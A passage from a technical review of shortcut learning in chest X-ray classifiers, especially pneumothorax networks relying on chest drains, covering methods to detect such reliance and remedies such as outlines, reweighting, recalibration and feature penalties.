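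If a classifier scores each disease separately, adding fluid around the lung shouldn't raise its score for a hernia. All four classifiers tested showed this kind of rise. For the foundation model ELIXR-B, scores for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung tissue) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but an added lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

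How much of this is a shortcut depends on what the edits changed. A radiologist and a radiology resident assessed 800 edited films between them. They judged 93% realistic, and for the six findings used in the test, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of films. But an enlarged heart also appeared, without being requested, in 92% of films edited to show edema and 35% to 50% of those edited to show other findings, so a classifier that reported an enlarged heart in those films was right.

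The readers saw no unedited films for comparison, so the 93% may be too high. Cooke and colleagues also used three networks to measure how similar the edited films were to the originals. With one network, the edited film was closer to the original than a real later film of the same patient was, but with another it was clearly further away. Changes too subtle for a reader to notice could still affect a classifier.

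A control edit would help separate the two effects. The developer could run the same editing program with an instruction that should change nothing, then subtract any resulting change in score. For a drain, the developer could erase a strip of the same size elsewhere in the chest, as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as a control for side markers. A drain that crosses the edge of the lung needs extra care because erasing it can also blur the pleural line.

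### Heat maps

Heat maps, such as the saliency maps of the COVID-19 classifiers, can suggest a shortcut even when nobody suspects one. They are much less useful for confirming that a classifier relies on the lung.

Drains often lie within the pneumothorax, so a bright patch there could mean that the classifier detected the air, the drain or both, even if the patch matches a radiologist's outline. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* reports that, for a classifier corrected for drains, the brightest point of the map fell inside the outlined pneumothorax 17.8 times as often as expected by chance on SIIM-ACR. If the outline covered 2% of each film, the brightest point would fall inside it on only about 36% of films, and some of those points could be on drains.

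Achara and colleagues add that people usually inspect heat maps one film at a time and can only recognise cues that they can see. Their method, OSCAR, compares maps across a whole test set instead. To apply it to drains, a developer would need three classifiers:

- the pneumothorax classifier under suspicion
- a second pneumothorax classifier, trained on films in which drains are equally common in positives and negatives
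- a drain detector, trained on the same balanced films

The program makes a heat map for every test film with each classifier, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all films. If the suspect classifier's ranking is more like the drain detector's than the balanced classifier's ranking is, the suspect classifier probably relies on drains or on something in the same places. The program also tests whether the resemblance could be due to chance and maps the regions responsible for it.

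OSCAR needs a label for whether each training film has the cue, but nobody has to outline the cue on the film. In the chest X-ray test described earlier, the cue was the patient's sex, which affects roughly the same regions in every patient. A drain can enter on either side and at different heights, so taking a median over hundreds of films could blur it.

Covering part of the film is a cruder test that doesn't use heat maps. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers still did well on chest X-rays with the lungs covered. A good score on such films shows that there are useful cues outside the lungs. A poor score wouldn't rule out that a classifier uses drains, because covering the lungs would hide most of the drain too.

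### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is a search for groups of similar films, called *slices*, on which a classifier does unusually badly. It needs disease labels but no list of suspected cues. The clustering experiment of 2019 was an early version. Olesen and colleagues developed the idea further for pneumothorax and atelectasis, training a ResNet-50 for each condition on films from NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert.

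Their method has four steps:

1. Take the features that the classifier computes just before its final score. Any cue that the last layer uses must be present in these numbers.
2. Compress the features to 128 numbers by inserting one extra layer and training only that layer to predict the disease. Standard compression methods keep whatever varies most between films, while this one favours whatever affects the prediction.
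3. Cluster positives and negatives separately with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points. A statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary clusters sets their number.
4. Rank the clusters by Brier score. To avoid choosing a small cluster that looks bad by chance, resample the films in each cluster many times and compare the ends of the resulting ranges instead of the averages.

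A person then tries to work out how the best and worst slices differ. Olesen and colleagues used existing drain labels to do this for pneumothorax. They write that the worst slice of negatives had fewer drains than average and the worst slice of positives had more. This is probably a mistake, because a classifier that relied on drains would produce the opposite pattern. Their next result does fit reliance on drains, since films with a drain received higher scores in both archives and both sexes, whether or not they were positive.

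For atelectasis, the researchers had no cue in mind beforehand. They noticed heart monitor wires while looking through the slices, then labelled 100 films from each slice to check. The table gives the share of films with wires.

| | Best slice | Worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The classifier did best on positives with wires and worst on negatives with wires, as it would if wires raised its score. Labelling 400 films, far fewer than either archive holds, was enough to reveal this pattern. But Olesen and colleagues got the idea from the same slices they then labelled. The classifier may also have responded to some other sign of severe illness that tends to accompany wires. Erasing the wires would be a more direct test.

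### A gap between men and women

Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, even when the training set had equal numbers of each. Researchers had largely ruled out breast shadows as the cause. Olesen and colleagues suspected chest drains, because men and women in the archives differed in how often they had one.

In CheXpert, about half of the films positive for pneumothorax showed a drain, in both men and women. Among the negative films, 23.0% of men's showed a drain but only 14.7% of women's, so a drain is weaker evidence of pneumothorax in a man. A rule that predicted pneumothorax from the presence of a drain alone would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, even though the rule is the same for both.

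They tested the explanation by comparing the AUC for men and women under two conditions. When drains appeared at their natural frequency, the difference was significant (*p* < 0.001). When they chose test films so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (*p* > 0.1). They conclude that drains cause a large part of the gap.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the *p*-values are weaker evidence than they look because they come from ten repeated splits of the same archive. They mainly test whether the gap persists when the network is retrained, not whether it would appear in new patients. A difference can also be real without being statistically significant. And balancing drains partly balances whatever goes with them, such as other tubes or more severe illness. Olesen and colleagues mention differences in patients' other diseases as a possible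 explanation.

Slice discovery can also fail at the last step, when a person has to recognise what the images in a slice have in common. Anyone who knows what to look for can see drains and wires, but they may not be able to see a difference in image processing.

### Searching without labels for groups

Some newer methods don't need patient or scanner records to look for groups of films on which a classifier performs poorly. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted one such slice discovery method, DOMINO, to form groups without disease labels. Their version describes each film using features from a CLIP model trained on ordinary images, together with the scores of the classifier under test. A Gaussian mixture model then sorts the films into 15 groups. Disease labels are still needed afterwards to measure the classifier's accuracy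 in each group.

They first tested the method by adding two artificial marks to CheXpert films, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each mark was more common on films labelled with an enlarged heart. A conventional analysis that used labels only for the lines missed the much larger differences in accuracy caused by the tag. The groups found by clustering reproduced those differences, although the method had no labels for either mark.

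On unaltered CheXpert films, the method repeatedly found groups on which the classifier was less than 60% accurate, compared with about 90% for most groups. Dividing the films by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group with accuracy that low. But the groups the method found didn't correspond well to any of those attributes, so it isn't clear what their films had in common.

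Part of the low accuracy may result from how the method groups films. It does so partly by the classifier's own score, which has a large weight. A group of films that all score close to the cut-off will have poor accuracy with almost any classifier, even if the films look nothing alike. Bissoto and colleagues chose the weight to keep groups coherent as well as different in accuracy, but on CheXpert they could only check coherence against recorded attributes. A developer would still have to look at the films to find out whether they share a cue.

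In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) group X-rays without using the classifier. They use a Fourier transform to measure how much of each X-ray is broad shading and how much is fine detail, then cluster X-rays with similar profiles. All three work for AZmed, which sells radiology software.

They trained networks on CheXpert to detect atelectasis, consolidation or pleural effusion, and tested them on films from four archives. The AUC varied more between their clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and numbers of positives, sometimes almost twice as much. The AUC was often much lower for films with unusual profiles, though in PadChest it was sometimes higher.

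This approach suits differences in sharpness, noise or image processing. A drain covers little of the film, so it should barely change the profile. Halimi and colleagues argue that clustering a network's own features can miss image-quality problems because networks learn to ignore such variation during training. That objection is weaker for shortcuts, since a cue that affects the score must leave some trace in the features.

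*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case in which a hospital lacks the records needed to divide patients into groups. Its method, CAPRA, uses the image to predict attributes such as age group, sex and beam direction, then corrects those predictions using a small set of films with known attributes. CAPRA can reveal that a classifier performs poorly in a group without attribute labels for every film, but someone has to choose the attributes first, so it would find a drain shortcut only if drains were among them.

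### Checks for one model and 500 films

A developer with a trained pneumothorax classifier and 500 films can test for the drain shortcut first and then look for others. The films should come from patients who were not in the training set.

1. Choose about 250 positives and 250 negatives. With the proportions of SIIM-ACR, they would include 66 positives without a drain and 28 negatives with one. A run of 500 ordinary emergency films, of which perhaps 2% are positive, would contain only about ten positives.

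2. Ask two people to label drains independently, without seeing the classifier's scores. Keep the films they are unsure about as a separate group, and check whether including them changes the result.

3. Compare the negatives with and without drains. At a cut-off of 0.5, the mixed classifier described earlier would flag about 23 of the 28 with a drain but only 12 of the 222 without one. Then calculate the AUC for positives without a drain against negatives with one. With 66 and 28 films, an AUC of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.13. That is precise enough to distinguish guessing from an AUC of 0.8, but not to detect a small effect.

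4. To look for other cues, set half of the films aside. From the other half, take the highest-scoring negatives and the lowest-scoring positives, and mix them with films that the classifier got right. Ask someone who doesn't know which are which to note every tube, wire, marker and unusual border. A few heat maps may suggest further things to look for.

5. Label any suspected cue on the half that was set aside, and repeat the comparison in step 3. A cue that someone noticed by searching through errors may have been a coincidence, so it needs a test on new films.

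6. Erase the cue from 20 or 30 films and score them again, with a control edit of the same size on each film. If the score changes much more than with the control, the classifier relies on the cue itself and not just on the kind of patient who has it.

Automatic clustering is a poor use of so few films, because fifteen groups would have only about 33 films each. Even if a classifier were 90% accurate on every kind of film, its accuracy on the worst of the 15 groups would be about 81% by chance. Bissoto and colleagues had more than 22,000 CheXpert films for forming their groups and as many again for testing them.

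## What reduces a model's reliance on the drain?

A remedy can fail because the drain still raises the score, or because the network remains poor at recognising air around the lung even after the drain loses its influence. Ranking undrained positives against drained negatives reveals the first problem, and ranking positives against negatives among films without drains reveals the second. Researchers have tried changing the labels, the mix of training films, the network's internal features and the final score, but few have published results for both tests.

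### Outlines of the air

An ordinary label applies to the whole film, so a network can predict it by finding the drain. An outline shows where the pneumothorax is. Rueckel and colleagues, several of whom worked for Siemens Healthineers, trained networks on outlines that join the edge of the lung to the chest wall. One part of each network learned to trace the lung edge, and another turned the result into a score.

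Algorithm 1 was trained on 112,120 public films with 4,992 positives. Of those positives, 47% had outlines, and the rest had labels mined from reports. Algorithm 2 was trained on 75,067 films with 3,993 positives, all with outlines that a radiologist had checked. The table gives their AUCs for one-sided pneumothoraces in the Munich test films.

| Positives | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
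| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| *Gap* | *0.166* | *0.061* |

The drain-only rule has an AUC of 0.81 on these films, so it would beat both Algorithm 1 and the best network trained on public data without outlines, for which Rueckel and colleagues report 0.778. They don't state whether that figure includes patients with a pneumothorax on both sides, but the rule would score 0.82 with those patients included. Only Algorithm 2 did better than the drain-only rule.

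The bell-curve model used earlier for CheXNet gives a rough estimate of how much a drain and a pneumothorax each raised the score. From Algorithm 1 to Algorithm 2, the drain's effect fell by about 40%, from 0.68 to 0.40 standard deviations, while the effect of a pneumothorax about tripled, from 0.45 to 1.41. For undrained positives against drained negatives, the same model gives an AUC of about 0.44 for Algorithm 1 and 0.76 for Algorithm 2. This agrees with the published description, in which Algorithm 1 lost all ability to separate these films and Algorithm 2 did significantly better for pneumothoraces over one centimetre.

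Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines, but Algorithm 2 also had different training data. More than half of its dataset came from hospitals instead of public archives, and 3.4% came from the hospital that supplied the test films. None of its positive films had labels mined from reports, so it avoided the unreliable labels on undrained films. Training the same network on the same films with and without the outlines would show how much the outlines helped.

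Some reliance on the drain remained, mainly for pneumothoraces under one centimetre. Many of these were too small to outline and so were left out of the training set, which Rueckel and colleagues suggest is why the reliance remained.

They also argue that outlines should weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified, because the annotator marks the disease and doesn't need to know what else is on the film. This is the best argument for the approach, but it applies less well to drains than to side markers. A drain often runs through the air it is removing, so the outline may enclose part of the drain.

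### Cropped lungs and boxes

*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built at IBM that first finds the lungs and then examines them with three networks. One classifies the cropped lung area, a second classifies four patches at the top and bottom of the lungs, and a third outlines the pneumothorax. The system averages or otherwise combines their results into one score. The test set held 1,962 films labelled by radiologists. Of these, 195 showed a pneumothorax, and 156 of those 195 also showed a drain.

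| Network | AUC, with drain | AUC, without drain |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Cropped lung area | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Four patches | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Outlines | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| All three combined | 0.960 | 0.948 |

The overall AUCs that Graf and colleagues report fit a weighted average of the AUCs for positives with and without a drain, so both groups were probably compared with the same negatives. A gap between the two columns is therefore meaningful, and it nearly disappeared in the combined system. But only 39 positives had no drain, so the AUC of 0.948 for that group has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

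The cropped lung area row is the most interesting because that network had no outlines to learn from and still showed no gap. Cropping can't fully explain this, since a drain crosses the lung area and the patches show a gap despite being cropped even more tightly. The network's training labels may matter more. They came from a private collection in which people read the relevant report sentences and sorted them by hand.

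Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of annotation for pneumothorax as well as for fractures. Their network trained on boxes located the air in NIH films far better than CheXNet did, with a localisation score of 0.55 versus 0.04. But its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.87 versus 0.84 on NIH films and 0.85 versus 0.83 on PadChest, where the difference was not significant.

They did not split these results by drain status, and the NIH films probably include the ones Graf and colleagues used, where 80% of positives have a drain. A network can score well on such films without locating any air. The small improvement in AUC could therefore be larger among undrained patients, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

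### Balancing the training films

Outlines take a radiologist's time. It is cheaper to change how much each film counts in training, as long as someone or something has labelled the drains. The usual method gives the four combinations of drain and disease equal total weight. If $N$ is the number of films and $n_g$ the number in group $g$, each film in that group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N}{4\,n_g}$$

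The table applies this to the SIIM-ACR subset that Li and colleagues counted. Its last column gives each group's average penalty for the simple network described earlier, which detects only the drain.

| Group | Films | Weight | Penalty before balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, drain | 1,753 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Positive, no drain | 626 | 1.90 | 1.48 |
| Negative, drain | 266 | 4.47 | 2.03 |
| Negative, no drain | 2,113 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

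With these weights, a drain is equally common in positives and negatives, so the simple network cannot use it to tell them apart and gives every film a score of 0.5. A real network has to use other features of the film. But 266 films now carry a quarter of the total weight, and a large network may memorise them. Discarding films until the groups are equal in size would avoid the uneven weights but leave only 1,064 of the 4,758 films.

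Errors in the drain labels make the correction less effective, but it still helps. In the earlier automatic detector example, just over a quarter of the "drain" labels on negatives were wrong. After balancing on those labels, about 37% of the weighted negatives and half of the weighted positives would have real drains. A drain would then still raise the odds of pneumothorax by about a third, whereas before balancing it multiplied them by 6.6.

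Evidence from other shortcuts suggests that balancing the training data works well. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lung in CheXpert films, chosen so that the patient's sex matched the label 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on films with the opposite link. The AUC was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.84 after training that repeated the rare combinations of sex and label more often.

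The results for drains are weaker. Kina and Petersen tested a method that freezes a trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small balanced set. For a DenseNet trained on CheXpert, the AUC for separating positives without drains from negatives with drains rose from 0.23 to 0.45, still no better than guessing (0.5). Retraining one layer is a weaker intervention than training on balanced data from the start, and the balanced set may have been too small.

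### Training for the worst group

Balancing lowers the average penalty over the four groups. A stricter objective lowers the penalty of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $L$ for the usual penalty on film $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Researchers call this method group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. For the simple network in the table, the worst group is the negatives with a drain, which have a penalty of 2.03. Training lowers that penalty until another group becomes the worst. By the end, all four groups have a penalty of 0.69 and the drain has no influence. The average penalty rises from 0.47 to 0.69.

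This objective needs a drain label for every training film so that each film can be assigned to a group. It is also sensitive to wrong disease labels. If 40% of the undrained positives in NIH-CXR14 really show no pneumothorax, that group may perform worst because so many of its labels are wrong. The objective would then push the network hardest to fit those wrong labels. Kina and Petersen did not include Group DRO in their comparison of methods on drains.

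### Correcting the score afterwards

Kina and Petersen's own proposal starts from the observation that ordinary training calibrates each drain group to its own share of positives. Their remedy recalibrates both groups to the same share. If $\pi_g$ is the share of positives in drain group $g$ and $\pi^*$ is the common share, the correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

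In the simple example, the odds for the man with chest pain were 0.9 before he had a drain and 20 afterwards, although his lung looked the same. With $\pi^*$ set to one half, the correction divides the first figure by 0.30 and the second by 6.6, so both films have odds of about 3, or a probability of 75%.

Kina and Petersen use the validation films to fit a separate correction curve for each drain group. They also propose score matching, a training penalty on any difference in average score between drained and undrained films of the same class. The table gives AUCs for the two extreme pairings.

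| Network and films | Method | Drain only on positives | Drain only on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | ordinary | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| | recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | ordinary | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| | recalibrated | 0.893 | 0.731 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | ordinary | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| | recalibrated | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | ordinary | 0.898 | 0.642 |
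| | recalibrated | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| | score matching | 0.773 | 0.890 |

The first two rows fit the theory closely. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.73 from the lung alone and gives the drain the full weight that the training films justify, where 75% of positives and 25% of negatives had a drain. The bell-curve model then predicts AUCs of 0.99 and 0.12 for the two pairings. So the DenseNet's scores already included the lung evidence, but the drain's larger effect masked it. Kina and Petersen similarly conclude that the problem lies more in the network's final layer than in its features.

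They also report that recalibration did better on SIIM-ACR than a 2022 method by Saab and colleagues, which uses boxes or outlines to encourage a network to base its prediction on the diseased region. If recalibration really does as well, it could achieve the same result with much less annotation work.

Recalibration seems to have overcorrected the two foundation models. They then did better when only the negatives had drains than when only the positives did, which suggests that a drain now lowers the score. But each pairing compares just 25 positives with 25 negatives, so an AUC of 0.73 could be off by about 0.14 in either direction. Kina and Petersen also left out CheXpert films with uncertain drain scores, so fainter drains may be harder to correct for.

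A more basic limit is that recalibration applies one curve to all films without a drain, so it should leave their order unchanged. In the emergency department example, where 20 of 1,000 undrained patients have a pneumothorax, the mixed classifier finds about seven and raises about 50 false alarms. After the correction, it would find 14 and raise about 270 false alarms. Lowering the cut-off would have exactly the same effect. The correction would help more in a queue that mixes new patients with those who already have drains, because untreated patients would no longer wait behind treated ones.

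A hospital also needs to know whether each new film shows a drain before it can choose the right curve. A second network could detect drains, but its mistakes would carry over into the corrected score. Score matching avoids this problem because it needs drain labels only during training.

### Separating the drain from the disease

Another approach changes the features that the network computes. The network divides them into two sets, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and uses $z_1$ to predict the disease and $z_2$ to predict the unwanted cue. An extra term penalises any statistical dependence between the sets:

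$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

$D$ is zero when the two sets are independent, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training enforces independence. Müller and Berens compared several choices of $D$, along with an adversarial method that trains a second classifier to predict the cue and the main network to prevent it from doing so.

On the CheXpert films with the link between sex and fluid reversed, the best separation methods had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for balancing alone and 0.64 for the adversarial method alone. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extended separation to several cues at once in *MIMM-X*, with similar results. When both sex and age were misleading, their method was 70.4% accurate, against 70.3% for balancing and 42.6% for ordinary training. They argue for separation mainly because it avoids enlarging the training set, but someone still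 has to name and label every cue in advance.

Neither group tested drains. Sex affects the whole film, whereas a drain is a thin object in one part of it. Fay and colleagues shrank their films to 96 by 96 pixels, so each pixel covers about four millimetres, which is too coarse to show most pleural lines.

Separate labels for drains may not be enough to stop a model from relying on drains when their link to the disease is very strong. Seah and colleagues credit such labels for the resilience of Annalise's commercial product, but Müller and Berens' baseline learned to predict both fluid and sex from separately labelled examples, with no penalty for mixing them, and still relied on sex to predict fluid.

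Their measurements also show that a network's features can retain information about a cue even when its predictions don't rely on it. After balancing, a simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time, compared with 52% after one of the best separation methods. Balancing and that method had almost the same AUC on the reversed films.

### Penalising the use of the drain

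If a network can recognise a drain without relying on it, the penalty can apply to the reliance alone. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this with a frozen foundation model, RAD-DINO, and a one-layer classifier on its 768 features. They averaged the features of films with drains and of films without, and took the difference as a "drain direction" $v$. If the classifier's weights are $w$, the simplest form of their penalty is

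$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2$$

The extra term is zero when moving along the drain direction has no effect on the score.

In the training set, every film with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, and no other film did. It had 576 CheXpert films with both and 576 with neither. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, and the researchers reported *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among these groups. The classifier reached 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when trained on balanced films. The penalty closed most of that gap.

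To find the direction, they used another 600 films with known drain status, balanced across the four groups. They then tried to do without drain labels. A program broke the foundation model's features into thousands of simpler ones, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the 120 that best separated positives from negatives on how far each reflected something other than evidence of pneumothorax. Besides drains, it identified heart monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. Penalties based on the features it identified matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases.

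That result matters more than the accuracy because, in one version of the experiment, nobody told the language model to look for drains. The accuracy is poor: the model was right for 14 of 25 patients (56%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%), while a coin toss would be right about half the time in every group. Fel and colleagues also chose the best settings on a validation set of only 100 patients. The experiment shows that a penalty can do roughly what balancing does when balanced films are unavailable, but neither method produced a useful classifier from these features.

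### A clinician's request

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes a less artificial test. A clinician asked a coding agent for a pneumothorax classifier and warned it about drains. The agent trained a drain detector and used it to label the films in NIH-CXR14. It then balanced the four groups, added an adversarial classifier, and used two general techniques that discourage overconfident scores.

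On the NIH test films, the partial correlation between predicted pneumothorax and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that were on films with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the expected 16%. The share of missed cases that were on films without a drain fell from 84% to 32%.

The outside tests are better evidence that the network had learned more about lungs. On films without drains, its AUC rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, from 0.873 to 0.963 on a public collection called VinDr-CXR, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on films from Nagoya, Japan. A correction to the scores alone could not have produced these gains. But the agent changed several things at once, so the study can't show whether balancing, the adversarial classifier or the general techniques caused them.

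The classifier is still not ready for an emergency department. At its default cut-off, it misses 32% of pneumothoraces on films without a drain. The agent's guide for users explains that this cut-off favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity.

### Costs and needs

The same classifier finds only 55% of pneumothoraces in patients who already have a drain, and its guide includes a warning against using it for them. Some loss of sensitivity in these patients is unavoidable when a classifier stops relying on the drain. When the mixed classifier uses the drain, it flags 99% of drained patients with a pneumothorax, but only because it also flags most drained patients without one. Without the drain, it would flag 72% of those with a pneumothorax, which measures how well it detects the condition from the lung itself.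 The loss matters if a hospital uses the software to decide when to remove drains, and the software should be tested separately for that purpose.

The remedies also differ in what a developer has to provide.

| Remedy | Extra labels for training | Drain status needed for each new film? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines or boxes | location of the disease | no |
| Balancing, worst-group training | drain status of every film | no |
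| Recalibration | drain status of validation films | yes |
| Separating features | drain status of every film | no |
| Penalising a direction | drain status of a few hundred films, or a language model's judgement | no |

Only outlines and the language model's choices offer any protection against a cue that nobody has identified. None of the experiments on drains checked whether the corrected networks still used the clips, electrodes and trapped air that often accompany a drain.

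Many of the tests also used films selected to create a particular link between the shortcut and the label. In Fel and colleagues' training set, the drain matched the label every time, whereas in SIIM-ACR it does so on 81% of films. A remedy may look more valuable against such an extreme shortcut than it would in an ordinary archive. Rueckel and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting test films for the presence or absence of a pneumothorax, not of a drain. But their comparison, like those at IBM and with the coding agent, changed several things at once.

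Graf and colleagues came closest to measuring a benefit to patients. They ran their system on 20,000 studies and looked for films on which it detected a pneumothorax but no drain, and whose report mentioned no pneumothorax. The drain detector was useful here because it excluded patients whose doctors already knew about the pneumothorax. A radiologist confirmed that nine of the 62 flagged studies showed a pneumothorax that the original report had missed. Nobody reread the other studies, so the number of cases missed by both the report and the system is unknown.
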